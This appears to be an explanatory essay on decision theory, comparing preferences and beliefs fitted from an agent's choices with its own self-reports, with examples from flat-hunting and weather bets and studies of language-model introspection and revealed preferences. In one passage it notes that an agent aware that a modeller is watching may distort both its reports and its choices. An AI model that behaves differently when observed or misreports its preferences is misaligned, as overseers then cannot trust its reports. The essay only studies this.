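# When an agent's own view of its preferences and beliefs differs from the model fitted to its behaviour

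## What the agent says, what it chooses and what a modeller infers

Decision theory describes an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, by its beliefs and its preferences. Beliefs are the probabilities the agent attaches to possible states of the world. Theorists usually write preferences as *utilities*, numbers assigned to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A modeller cannot observe either directly, but can watch the agent choose and work back to beliefs and utilities that would produce the same choices. The modeller can also ask the agent. The two methods often give different answers, and it is seldom obvious which to believe.

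Much of the confusion comes from conflating the operative process, the fitted model and the self-report. The *operative process* is whatever in the agent produces its choices, such as the working of a brain in a person or a long calculation in a language model (a program trained on a lot of text to produce more text). The *fitted model* is the set of beliefs and utilities that a modeller assigns to the agent because they reproduce its observed choices. The *self-report* is what the agent says, when asked, about its own beliefs, preferences or likely behaviour. The modeller and the agent describe the operative process from different evidence, and either can be wrong, or both can be wrong even when they agree.

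Suppose an agent is choosing between flats that differ in size, street noise and rent. The modeller offers it many pairs of flats and records which one it picks from each. When asked what it is looking for, the agent says it wants space, quiet and a low rent.

### From choices to weights

The usual tool for the modeller's half of this is the logistic choice model, or logit model. For two flats, A and B, it reads:

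$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_{size}\,d_{size} \;+\; w_{noise}\,d_{noise} \;+\; w_{price}\,d_{price})}}$$

P(A) is the probability that the agent chooses A over B. Each *d* is flat A's value on one attribute minus flat B's, divided by the attribute's range in the experiment. Dividing by the range puts square metres, decibels and euros on a common scale. If sizes run from 30 to 80 square metres and A is 10 square metres larger, *d* for size is 10/50, or 0.2. Each *w* is a weight, the utility that a full-range difference on that attribute adds. It is positive if the agent favours more of the attribute and negative if it favours less. The formula uses the constant *e*, about 2.718, to turn the weighted sum, which can be any number, into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 1 gives 73% and a sum of 3 gives 95%.

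The shape of the curve comes from an assumption about what the modeller cannot see. Each flat has a utility V that the modeller can compute from its attributes, plus a random part that covers everything else, such as a misread line or a passing mood. TFResource's *Chapter 4 The Multinomial Logit Model* shows that if the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option *i* from a menu is e^V for that option divided by the sum of e^V over all the options. With only two flats, dividing top and bottom by e^V for flat A gives the formula above. TFResource's *Chapter 3 Utility-based Choice Theory* explains that utility here has no zero point. Only differences in utility affect the probabilities, so adding ten to the utility of every flat changes nothing.

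To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* to estimate how language models trade missed diagnoses against false alarms. They note that multiplying all the weights and the size of the random part by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the signs and ratios of the weights are meaningful but their absolute sizes alone are not. Some modellers also add a constant for the pull of whichever option comes first. This is a sensible precaution with language models, since Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found large position biases in several of the 20 they tested in *AI Revealed Preferences*.

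In this made-up example, sizes run from 30 to 80 square metres, noise from 30 to 70 decibels and monthly rent from €800 to €1,800. The modeller fits weights of 4 on size, 2 on noise and −5 on price. When asked for its own weights on the same scale, the agent gives 4, −2 and −5. The modeller then offers the agent four new pairs, 20 times each.

| Flat A compared with flat B | Chance of A, fitted weights | Chance of A, self-reported weights | Times the agent chose A, out of 20 |
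|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m² larger, 20 dB louder, €100 dearer | 79% | 33% | 16 |
| 20 m² larger, 4 dB louder, €100 dearer | 79% | 71% | 15 |
| 5 m² larger, 4 dB quieter, €500 dearer | 9% | 13% | 2 |
| same size, 24 dB quieter, €100 cheaper | 33% | 85% | 7 |

For the top row, the fitted weights give 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.3, which the formula converts to 79%. The self-reported weights give −0.7, or 33%. When the flats are about equally noisy, size or price decides the choice and the wrong sign doesn't matter. A modeller who tested only such pairs would conclude that the agent knows itself very well. But about two times in three, the agent turns down a flat that is quieter, cheaper and no smaller, and it still says that it wants quiet.

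A single summary score can hide this. In this example, the correlation between the fitted and reported weights, a common score, is 0.88, which looks excellent even though the report has one of three signs backwards.

Real data show a similar pattern. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each described by four graded attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. The fitted model predicted 80.4% of held-out choices, but the attribute named by the language model matched the one that mattered most in the fitted model only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes were nearly tied. Freedman and Toni call their fitted model an "operational reconstruction" of the decision and deny that it gives direct access to the truth.

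### Stated and revealed, conscious and transparent

A *revealed preference* is inferred from an agent's choices, while a *stated preference* is one the agent expresses in words. Researchers draw the line between them in different places. *Balancing choice and socioeconomic realities*, a study of decisions about egg freezing, follows a strict economic usage in which revealed preferences come from actual behaviour in markets. Surveys yield stated preferences, even when they ask people to choose between hypothetical options. By that definition, the choices between flats described above are stated preferences unless the agent has to move into the flat it picks. Wang and colleagues are nearly as strict with language models. They call a choice between two tasks revealed because the model must then perform the task it picked, and they reject an earlier experiment that used imaginary trolley cases.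 *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is looser and accepts a single token of output (a word or piece of a word) in a forced choice. The looser usage is convenient here, as long as we check whether the choice in each experiment had consequences.

Neither kind of preference has to match what is good for the agent. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses a separate term, normative preferences, for the agent's actual interests. A tenant may choose noisy flats and frankly state a preference for them, yet sleep badly for years because of the noise.

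A *conscious aspect* of an agent's decision-making is a belief or preference that the agent can notice and report as its own. Applied to a language model, the term means only that the model can access the belief or preference to report it, whether or not it has experiences. A *transparent aspect* is a belief or preference that shapes choices without the agent noticing it, because the agent attends to the options and not to how it weighs them. If the agent in the example really does favour noise, it may find the loud flat lively and the quiet one dreary, and both impressions may seem to it to be facts about the flats. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses "transparent" in a similar sense. In his *Precis of Being No One*, a model of the world is transparent when the system that has it cannot recognise it as a model.

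Other philosophers use "transparent" in a different sense. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) retells Gareth Evans's observation that a person asked "do you believe there will be a third world war?" answers by thinking about the world, just as they would if asked "will there be a third world war?" Alex Byrne later turned this observation into a rule, which *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* quotes: if p, believe that you believe that p. In this tradition, looking outward is a *method* of knowing one's own mind, whereas in the sense used here it keeps the agent's weighting out of its view. Evans's method works for "do I believe this street is noisy?" but helps much less with "how much does noise count with me?", because examining the street does not show how much weight the agent gives to noise.

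Economists use *unawareness* to mean failing to conceive of a possibility at all, as opposed to thinking it impossible. A tenant is unaware of the possibility that the landlord might sell the building if she has never thought of it, but not if she has considered it and ruled it out.

### Accurate reports and caused reports

Even if the agent had reported the sign on noise correctly, we would not know how it arrived at the answer. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish two properties that a good self-report should have. A self-report is *faithful* when it agrees with the preferences recovered from the agent's choices, and *grounded* when the process that produces the choices also produces the report. An agent might say "large and cheap" because most tenants want that, and be right about itself by luck. Atkinson and colleagues call a system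 whose reports are accurate but ungrounded a "correct confabulator".

An agent has *privileged access* when it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this a condition of any test of introspection, because a report that an outsider could have worked out from the question alone is not evidence of introspection. A report can be faithful without privileged access. According to *How people know their risk preference*, when people are asked how much risk they like to take, they recall revealing things they have done and infer the answer from those, much as an economist would. Their reports are informative, but a friend with the same memories could have given them.

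### How a gap can arise

When the fitted weight on noise is positive and the agent says it wants quiet, at least four explanations are open.

The fitted model may be wrong. Noisy flats tend to be central, and the modeller didn't record location. If an agent dislikes noise but badly wants to live in the centre, and uses noise to guess which flats are central, the fitted weight on noise will be positive even though the agent's self-report was right. The model will keep predicting well as long as noise and location go together, but will fail when someone offers the agent a flat that is both quiet and plainly central. Beliefs add a further difficulty. If the agent avoids a flat beside a vacant plot, it may think there is a 50% chance of building work and mind it moderately (a weight of −2), or think there is a 10% chance and mind it a great deal (a weight of −10). Either way, the prospect of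 building work lowers the flat's expected utility by 1, so the choice fits both explanations. Yamin and colleagues ask for the probabilities separately for this reason. *Identification* is the question of whether the available data single out one fitted model or leave several that fit equally well, and formal results show that choices alone often leave several.

The self-report may instead be wrong. The agent may favour noise without having noticed, so when asked it repeats what tenants generally say. Research on people gives this explanation some support. Singh and colleagues cite many earlier findings that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

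The agent may also know what it likes but distort the report, perhaps because the letting agent's brochure praises quiet streets, or because a taste for noise sounds odd. *How people know their risk preference*, which on the whole defends self-reports, concedes that applicants for a job as a financial manager could lie to hide a taste for risk, and that they could also hide it in laboratory choice tasks, where little money is at stake. The second point deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an agent that knows a modeller is watching can distort its choices too.

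Finally, the agent may have no settled preference to find. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes a continuing debate over whether preferences exist before a choice reveals them or the agent constructs them when choosing. People's choices systematically violate the standard requirements of consistency and independence from context, according to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on the idea of "true preference" in economics. Variation alone is weak evidence that a preference is unsettled, because an agent with fixed weights and some randomness can also pick flat A 16 times out of 20. Stronger evidence is a shift in those frequencies when the modeller changes something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the flats or the *elicitation protocol* (the exact way of asking, including the wording and the answers allowed). Freedman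 and Toni conclude that the language models they tested had probabilistic, local priorities rather than a fixed hidden preference.

These explanations can all be true at once. An agent could have a weak and shifting taste for noise and fail to notice it, while the modeller forgot to account for location.

### Why the question is now asked of language models

Language models already support decisions in medicine and other fields where it matters how they weigh one kind of error against another, and asking them is the easiest way to find out. They are also unusually good subjects. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave each of two models 5,000 test decisions, each in a fresh context (the text a model has in front of it when it answers). They asked for the weights in separate fresh contexts, so that neither model could infer its preferences from its earlier answers,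 which human subjects cannot forget on demand. Experiments can also be cheap, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs on 20 models for about $800. Researchers can also inspect the process that produces the choices, at least in models whose internals they can obtain. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for each candidate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats the gap between the scores of two answers as the gap in utility between two options, which is the weighted sum in the formula above. One trial can therefore give a modeller a number that would take dozens of repeated choices to estimate in a person. That number is only the last step of the calculation, and by itself it does not show why noise counted for more than price.

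## What choices can and cannot show about beliefs and utilities

The modeller in the flats example assumed that the agent had weights and tried to find their values. Decision theorists first ask what conditions an agent's choices must meet for any beliefs and utilities to reproduce them, and they answer with *representation theorems*. Each theorem states that if choices satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then some model of a given type fits them. Usually the converse also holds.

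### What Savage's theorem proves

The best-known example is the theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. His agent chooses between *acts*, which specify what the agent gets in each possible state of the world, for example £10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. One axiom requires the agent to rank all the acts, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to compare two acts by looking only at the states in which their outcomes differ. Savage proved that if an agent's choices satisfy these and a few further axioms, there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average of the act's utilities weighted by the probabilities.

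Dekel and Lipman (2009) note in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* that an agent who satisfies the theorem's axioms behaves *as if* it had probabilities and calculated with them, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does. They call the informal account of a model its "story", and a story can mislead. In the story of the minimax regret model, for instance, the agent seems to dread learning later that another option would have been better. Some axiom systems for the model don't require the agent to find out anything afterwards, although the story suggests that the model applies only to agents who expect to.

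Choices alone can sometimes show that an agent has no single set of probabilities, even if the agent sincerely quotes some. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win a prize on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference would require red to be more probable than black. The second would require the reverse, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. No probabilities fit both choices, which together violate the sure-thing principle, the axiom Ellsberg was questioning. Supposing that the prize is worth more when one colour comes up doesn't explain the choices either, because yellow still adds the same value to both bets.

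### The agent who says 25 per cent

When the axioms do hold, a modeller might try to infer the agent's beliefs from its bets, as Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. An agent who would rather have £1 if A happens than £1 if B happens presumably thinks A more probable. Suppose an agent is indifferent between £1 if it rains and £1 if it is dry. By Ramsey's reasoning, it gives rain a probability of 50%, but when the modeller asks, it says 25%.

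Ramsey's inference depends on a pound being worth the same to the agent in both kinds of weather. Perhaps it isn't. The agent may cycle everywhere when it is dry and need taxis when it rains, so that an extra pound is worth three times as much in the rain. Take any bet that pays *x* pounds if it rains and *y* pounds if it is dry. The model with equal value and a 50% chance of rain gives it an expected utility of

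$$0.5x + 0.5y$$

and the model with a 25% chance of rain and triple value in the rain gives it

$$0.25 \times 3x + 0.75 \times y = 0.75x + 0.75y = 1.5\,(0.5x + 0.5y).$$

| Bet | Expected utility, 50% model | Expected utility, 25% model |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains, nothing if dry | 5 | 7.5 |
| Nothing if it rains, £10 if dry | 5 | 7.5 |
| £4 in any weather | 4 | 6 |
| £20 if it rains, lose £6 if dry | 7 | 10.5 |

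The 25% model's figure is 1.5 times the other model's for every bet, so both models rank all such bets the same way. If the agent values money less as it gets richer, we can replace *x* and *y* with the utilities of those sums, and the algebra is the same. Repeating each choice many times and counting the agent's mistakes doesn't distinguish the models either, because choice frequencies don't determine the overall scale of utility.

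Nothing is special about 25%. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general recipe. Write μ(s) for the probability of state *s* in one model that fits and *u* for the utilities in that state. Now pick any other probabilities μ̃(s), as long as none of them is zero, and rescale the utilities:

$$\tilde{u}_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde{\mu}(s)}\,u_s$$

Multiplying the new utility by the new probability gives the same product as before, so every act keeps its expected utility. A model that gives rain a 1% probability can fit the rain agent's choices only if money is worth 99 times as much when it rains as when it doesn't.

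Textbooks describe Savage's probabilities as unique, but they are unique only among models in which the value of an outcome does not vary with the state. Savage's axioms guarantee that such a model exists, with a single set of probabilities, but they do not show that the agent's values are in fact constant across states. Dekel and Lipman call this constancy a normalisation, meaning a convention that the modeller adopts because it is useful. Savage knew about the difficulty. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, quoted by Tsakas, he wrote that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

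The difficulty is worst where the agent has a stake in what happens. In Tsakas's main example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within the year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. A modeller who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way concludes that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. In fact she values money much more if he recovers, because she could spend it with him. She would have to value it 81 times more to produce these figures, which is hard to believe. A modeller who can limit how much the value of money varies between outcomes can at least narrow the range of probabilities the agent might hold. If a pound is worth at most three times as much in one kind of weather as in the other, the indifferent agent's probability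 of rain lies between 25% and 75%.

Paying the agent to be accurate makes no difference, although experimenters often pay for exactly that reason. A common method is the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the reported probability and what happened. If the rain agent believes 25% and reports *r*, its expected utility is proportional to

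$$0.25 \times 3\,[1-(1-r)^2] + 0.75\,[1-r^2],$$

which is highest when 0.75(1 − *r*) = 0.75*r*, so at *r* = 0.5. The agent who would have said 25% for nothing does best to say 50% for money. The payment has turned the question into another bet, with the same flaw as all the other bets. In Tsakas's example the wife would report 90%, and an experimenter who knew that the doctors said 10% might well accuse her of wishful thinking.

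### Recovering the belief

Tsakas's solution is to ask the agent about something else, such as the source of a forecast. Suppose the modeller shows the agent a forecast of rain and explains that there is a 50% chance that a meteorologist made it and a 50% chance that a machine produced it at random. The modeller then asks how probable it is that the forecast came from the machine if it rains, and how probable if it stays dry, and pays for accuracy on both answers. Say the agent answers 25% for rain and 75% for dry weather.

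Tsakas calls the source of the forecast a *proxy* for the weather, and it has to meet these conditions:

- The agent and the modeller both know the overall chance of each source, here 50% each.
- At least one possibility tells the agent nothing about the weather. If the machine made the forecast, the agent's probability of rain stays where it was before.
- The source and the weather are related, so that the agent's answers for rain and for dry weather differ. With more than two states, the sets of answers must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many possible sources as states.
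- Once the weather is settled, the agent doesn't care which source made the forecast.

The last condition makes the method work. When a bet pays only if it rains, both sides of the bet are in pounds received when it rains, so their triple value cancels and the agent has no reason to distort its answer.

Let *a* be the agent's probability of rain after seeing the forecast. Its two answers must average out to the 50% chance that the machine made the forecast, so 0.25*a* + 0.75(1 − *a*) = 0.5, which gives *a* = 0.5. The probability that it rains and the machine made the forecast is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Dividing by the machine's 0.5 gives 0.25, the agent's probability of rain if the forecast is worthless. This is also its probability before there was any forecast, so the agent was telling the truth. Tsakas applies the same method to the wife, using a drug trial in which her husband has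 an even chance of receiving a placebo. Her answers of 12.5% and 75% yield a belief of 10%.

The 50% model, with equal value in rain and dry, can still fit all these bets if the agent put the machine's chance at 37.5% after the modeller had told it 50%. So the result depends on the agent believing the announcement and updating by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas suggests extra measurements to correct for agents who update differently. He also concedes that no ordinary choice data can test whether the agent is indifferent to the proxy. He defends assuming this indifference on the grounds that the modeller can choose the proxy after finding out what the agent cares about. That seems right to me in practice, and a great improvement on the standard method, which just assumes that the agent doesn't care about the weather.

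If we fix the cyclist's belief at a 25% chance of rain, indifference between the two £1 bets implies that an extra pound is worth three times as much in the rain as in dry weather. Bets show how much an extra pound is worth in each state, but not how much the agent likes the state itself. Tsakas therefore goes too far in reading such a ratio as a preference for one state over the other, since the cyclist values money more in the rain because rain is a nuisance.

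### Agents who choose badly

The same ambiguity arises with goals. Alice is in the last round of a poker game with four tens, and only a straight flush can beat her. Bob has raised, and she can call or fold. If she wants the money and thinks Bob doesn't have the straight flush, she calls. She also calls if she is convinced he has it and wants to lose, because she hopes that a cheerful Bob will go home with her. If we change only her belief or only her goal, she folds. Her call rules out two of the four combinations without settling what she believes or what she wants. Earlier hands may not help, because she could have played hard all evening to make his final victory sweeter. Asking her may not help, because people have good reason to lie about both poker and attraction. Letting her raise would separate some of the explanations but add new ones about how she expects Bob to react.

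The example of Alice assumes that she plays well, given what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop even that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. They split a person into two parts. The *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The resulting behaviour is the *policy* π, so p(R) = π. They assume that the modeller knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so any difficulty in inferring R cannot come from a shortage of data.

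Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. For example, three different pairs of reward and planner fit the same observed behaviour. The person may value nothing and have a planner that just outputs that behaviour. They may value doing exactly what they do in each situation and have a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. Or they may hate doing exactly what they do and have a planner that always takes the smallest immediate reward.

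Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, won't rule out these silly planner-reward pairs, though most people expect it to. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. Each silly pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so its complexity is close to the minimum.

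Reversing a sensible pair also adds little complexity, only two minus signs. If p and R fit, then so does the reward −R with a planner that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then proceeds like p. In the flats example, the fitted weight of 2 on noise came with an assumption that the agent tends to pick the flat with the higher utility. If we reverse all the weights and assume that the agent tends to pick the flat with the *lower* utility, the minus signs cancel in the logit formula and every predicted probability stays the same. The signs of fitted weights are meaningful only because the modeller has already assumed that the agent is not systematically defeating itself.

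Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their reasons are plausible but don't prove it. A sensible account has to include a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to get such differences right. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, but admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one. The sign reversal needs only the much weaker assumption that the language can express a minus sign briefly.

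Even if all the pairs predict the same behaviour, the differences between them matter to anyone who means to act on the agent's preferences. "Loves noise" and "hates noise but always chooses badly" predict the same choice of flat, but a friend who is flat-hunting on the agent's behalf needs to know which is true. Such differences may not matter in physics. A related post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either one and it makes no practical difference which is more probable.

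### What can narrow the set

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that asking people about their own rationality can't settle the matter, because their judgements vary too much. They cite findings that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, that people disagree about the rational answer to well-known puzzles and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, and that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

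Question order may change how much someone says they mind noise, but it will rarely turn an aversion to agony into a love of it, so I think self-reports can still rule out absurd interpretations. A stronger objection to relying on them is that speaking is also behaviour. A planner that gets everything backwards can get its reports backwards too, and "I hate noise" then fits a love of noise perfectly. We can use self-reports to exclude this reversed pair of planner and preferences only if we assume that what people say they want is connected to what they do want in roughly the ordinary way. That assumption is very reasonable, but no amount of observation under this set-up will establish it.

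Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they specify what counts as a sensible reward or an approximately rational planner. They are not pessimistic about finding such assumptions. People constantly interpret one another and often agree, and since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Researchers can state some of these assumptions explicitly. Some have assumed that a person's errors come from particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and have inferred the biases and the preferences together. Another approach starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. Each method rules out the implausible pairs of planner and reward by assumption. The assumption can be wrong, but critics can see it and dispute it.

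In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo count the surplus of interpretations as a strength, because they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating talk of goals and beliefs as a stance that an observer chooses to take. They describe a system by naming a goal event and imagining an environment in which the system's behaviour maximises the chance that the event happens at least once. Every system has at least one such description, if only a trivial one, and usually many.

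McGregor and colleagues show that a modeller can always fit a system's behaviour with beliefs that update as though the system had not yet reached its goal, even when it has. Suppose someone posts several copies of a letter because she needs one to arrive. After posting the first, she keeps going as though it had gone astray, because if it did arrive, nothing she does now matters. A modeller could fit her choices with the belief that no copy has arrived, yet if asked, she would say that the first one probably has. McGregor and colleagues also show that a different description, with ordinary Bayesian updating, fits the same choices equally well. So her answer need not be a problem unless the modeller took the fitted belief literally.

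### Whether a fitted model can be wrong about the agent

Suppose the modeller fits the rain agent at 50%, but the agent sincerely says 25%. Behaviourists about decision theory deny that there is any error here, because they think preferences, utilities and probabilities only redescribe choices, and the fitted model does so accurately. The best-known recent defence of this view is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's case for "mindless economics" from 2008. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, take them to hold that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On that view, the 25% and 50% models are the same theory written differently, because they imply the same choices.

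Dekel and Lipman welcome evidence beyond choices, such as eye movements. Yet they would keep the model in which money has the same value in every state, even if a psychologist could measure utility directly and reported that the agent valued money three times as much in one state. Their reason is that the standard tools for analysing risk depend on constant value. If we use the rain agent's own 25% probability of rain instead of the model's 50%, a bet that pays £4 if it rains is worth £1 on average rather than £2. The agent still prefers the bet to a certain £1, so it now looks risk-seeking, although we have changed only how we represent its choices.

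I think Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, makes the best argument on this side. People choose out of habit, on impulse and after long thought, and economists have also fitted their models to rats and pigeons. A model that makes no claim about mental causes can cover all of these cases. Thoma adds that fitted preferences and everyday ones have different objects. Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, when they have an important meeting, and would have chosen the same drink each day even if their flatmate had mislaid it. No consistent ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits these choices, because they strictly prefer each to the other. The modeller has to rank much more detailed outcomes, such as tea on a meeting day when there is plenty of milk, and the person may never have formed an attitude to anything so specific. If they say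 "I prefer coffee", they are describing a broad liking that the model doesn't contain, so their report doesn't conflict with it.

That removes some apparent gaps, but the modeller and the agent in the flats example still disagree about whether the weight on noise is positive or negative. Thoma thinks we can infer broader attitudes from a pattern of detailed preferences. That inference can go wrong, so her behaviourism protects the fitted model from error by moving the risk to the inference.

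Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real states of the agent, which the model is meant to describe. Dietrich and List accuse behaviourists of confusing the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. The positive argument for mentalism starts from the premise that our best theories of economic decisions include things that play the part of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, we provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories require, as physicists did with electrons. Economics is a normal science, so we should accept that preferences and beliefs exist unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

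A behaviourist could reject the middle step, and Thoma in effect rejects the first, since she denies that preferences as modelled play the part of everyday desires. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the rain agent has some belief about rain. It doesn't settle whether that belief is 25% or 50%, because both models include one. Dietrich and List don't claim that it does. They advise looking for richer evidence, and illustrate this with a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one when the host offers large, medium and small. When only the medium and the small are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits these choices. He might be following a rule of politeness, or he might have intricate preferences over apples and the circumstances in which he takes them. His choices at the table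 fit both explanations, but a truthful guest would describe his reasons differently in each case, so his self-report is evidence about which is right.

An agent's own report of its preferences is evidence about them but does not settle what they are. For Dietrich and List, a state can count as a preference because of its role in producing action, even if the agent cannot notice it. A mentalist can therefore hold that an agent who says it wants quiet really has a taste for noise. Some philosophers hold more strictly that a preference is a considered judgement the agent can consciously access, and for them a sincere denial counts heavily against the fitted model.

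In practice the two camps often disagree less, because observing more choices can settle the question that the self-report was needed to answer. Suppose a dieter prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves both salad and chips, and likes a restaurant that serves only chips least. In one model, she would resist the chips but find it a strain. In another, due to Dekel and Lipman, she thinks she might give in. Both models fit her choice of restaurant equally well. She could probably tell us which is true, but we could also see what she eats over several visits to the restaurant that serves both. For the rain agent, bets on the weather alone can never settle the question, but bets on the source of a forecast can if we accept Tsakas's conditions. Tsakas points out that a behaviourist can accept the resulting 25% too, as a parameter in a larger model of choice. People who want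 the figure for their own decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella on the agent's advice, will care much more than the behaviourist does about whether it is also what the agent believes.

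## Theories of agents unaware of what moves them

The rain agent and its modeller disagreed about a probability, but both had rain in mind. An agent may also have no opinion about something in the modeller's description because it has never thought of it. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2009) shows that being unaware of an event and believing it has probability zero lead to different choices. He quotes a referee's remark that, by "folk wisdom", unawareness is often just another name for a belief with probability zero.

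### Schipper's test

The test relies on *null* events. An event is null for an agent if changing what the agent would get in that event never changes its choices. In symbols, let *f*<sub>E</sub>*g* be the act that pays what *f* pays if event E happens and what *g* pays otherwise. Then E is null if

$$f_E\,g \sim h_E\,g \quad \text{for all acts } f, g, h,$$

where ~ means that the agent is indifferent.

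Suppose an insurer offers a householder three policies that differ only in their small print. The plain policy has no special clause, the second pays an extra £1,000 if the street floods this year, and the third pays an extra £1,000 if it doesn't. The table shows the most that various householders would pay for each clause, assuming a pound is worth the same to them whether or not the street floods.

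| Householder | Flood clause | No-flood clause |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks a flood has a 10% chance | £100 | £900 |
| Is certain there will be no flood | £0 | £1,000 |
| Has never conceived of floods | £0 | £0 |

Schipper proves that this pattern is general. If an agent's choices satisfy his axioms, the agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null. If the event is null but its negation isn't, the agent has considered the event and given it probability zero. In his example, the buyer of a firm overlooks a clause about a possible lawsuit, and so doesn't care which side would bear the cost.

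The bottom row would be irrational in Savage's theory, because one of the two clauses is certain to pay. In that theory, every act has a payoff in each state on a single list. "Flood" and "no flood" cover the whole list, so an agent for whom both were null would be indifferent between all acts. Schipper replaces the single list with several, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Here the richer list contains "flood" and "no flood", and the poorer one contains a single state, a year described without reference to floods. Each policy has a payoff in every state on both lists, but the agent considers only the list that matches its own awareness, so a householder who has never conceived of floods sees all three policies as the plain policy.

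The axioms also assume that utility is not state-dependent, and the test relies on this assumption. Someone who expects to drown in any flood would have no use for money afterwards, so floods are null for them no matter how likely they think a flood is.

Schipper then shows that a modeller can fit an unaware agent with ordinary probabilities. The modeller merges the lists into one, which here has three states, and assigns zero probability to every state that isn't on the agent's own list. The model of the householder who has never conceived of floods assigns all the probability to the year in which the question doesn't arise, and none to "flood" or "no flood". Schipper calls this model "impersonal" and proves that it fits exactly the same choices as the model with separate lists.

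The impersonal model includes floods, which are missing from the householder's own view of the world. This gap is wider than the usual one between a model and a mind. The rain agent could adopt the modeller's 50% and reason with it, even if it never has. But as Schipper points out, nobody can reason with a zero probability of flood while remaining unaware of floods, because the thought "there is no chance of a flood" is itself about floods. In an earlier version of the paper, Schipper also complains that a zero probability now has to represent both disbelief and unawareness.

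If the modeller now asks how likely a flood is, the householder may well say 5%, although the model fitted to the earlier choices puts the probability at zero. The householder had no belief about how likely a flood was until the modeller asked, so the discrepancy doesn't show that the model misdescribed those choices or that the householder is misreporting.

### Knowing that something is missing

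Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, calls an agent *introspectively unaware* if it knows that it is unaware of something. In the paper's example, Hal will need a new phone in six months, and his mother, who will buy it for him, wants instructions today. If Hal is unsure only about prices and specifications, he loses nothing by committing today to a *contingent plan*, which says what to buy in each case. If he suspects that he will hear of a better phone in the meantime, he can't write a plan that picks it, so he may be willing to pay to postpone the choice.

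Piermont proves that when the number of possible states is finite, a fully aware agent always has some contingent plan that it would accept. An agent that rejects every plan must therefore think it might be unaware of something. It may be wrong, as in one of Piermont's examples, where the agent knows every option that exists but doesn't know that it does. An introspectively unaware agent may still commit if it expects to discover nothing better in time. Piermont mentions one other reason for refusing, the fear that a court won't uphold the contract. Hal might likewise hold back because he doesn't trust Avril to follow instructions.

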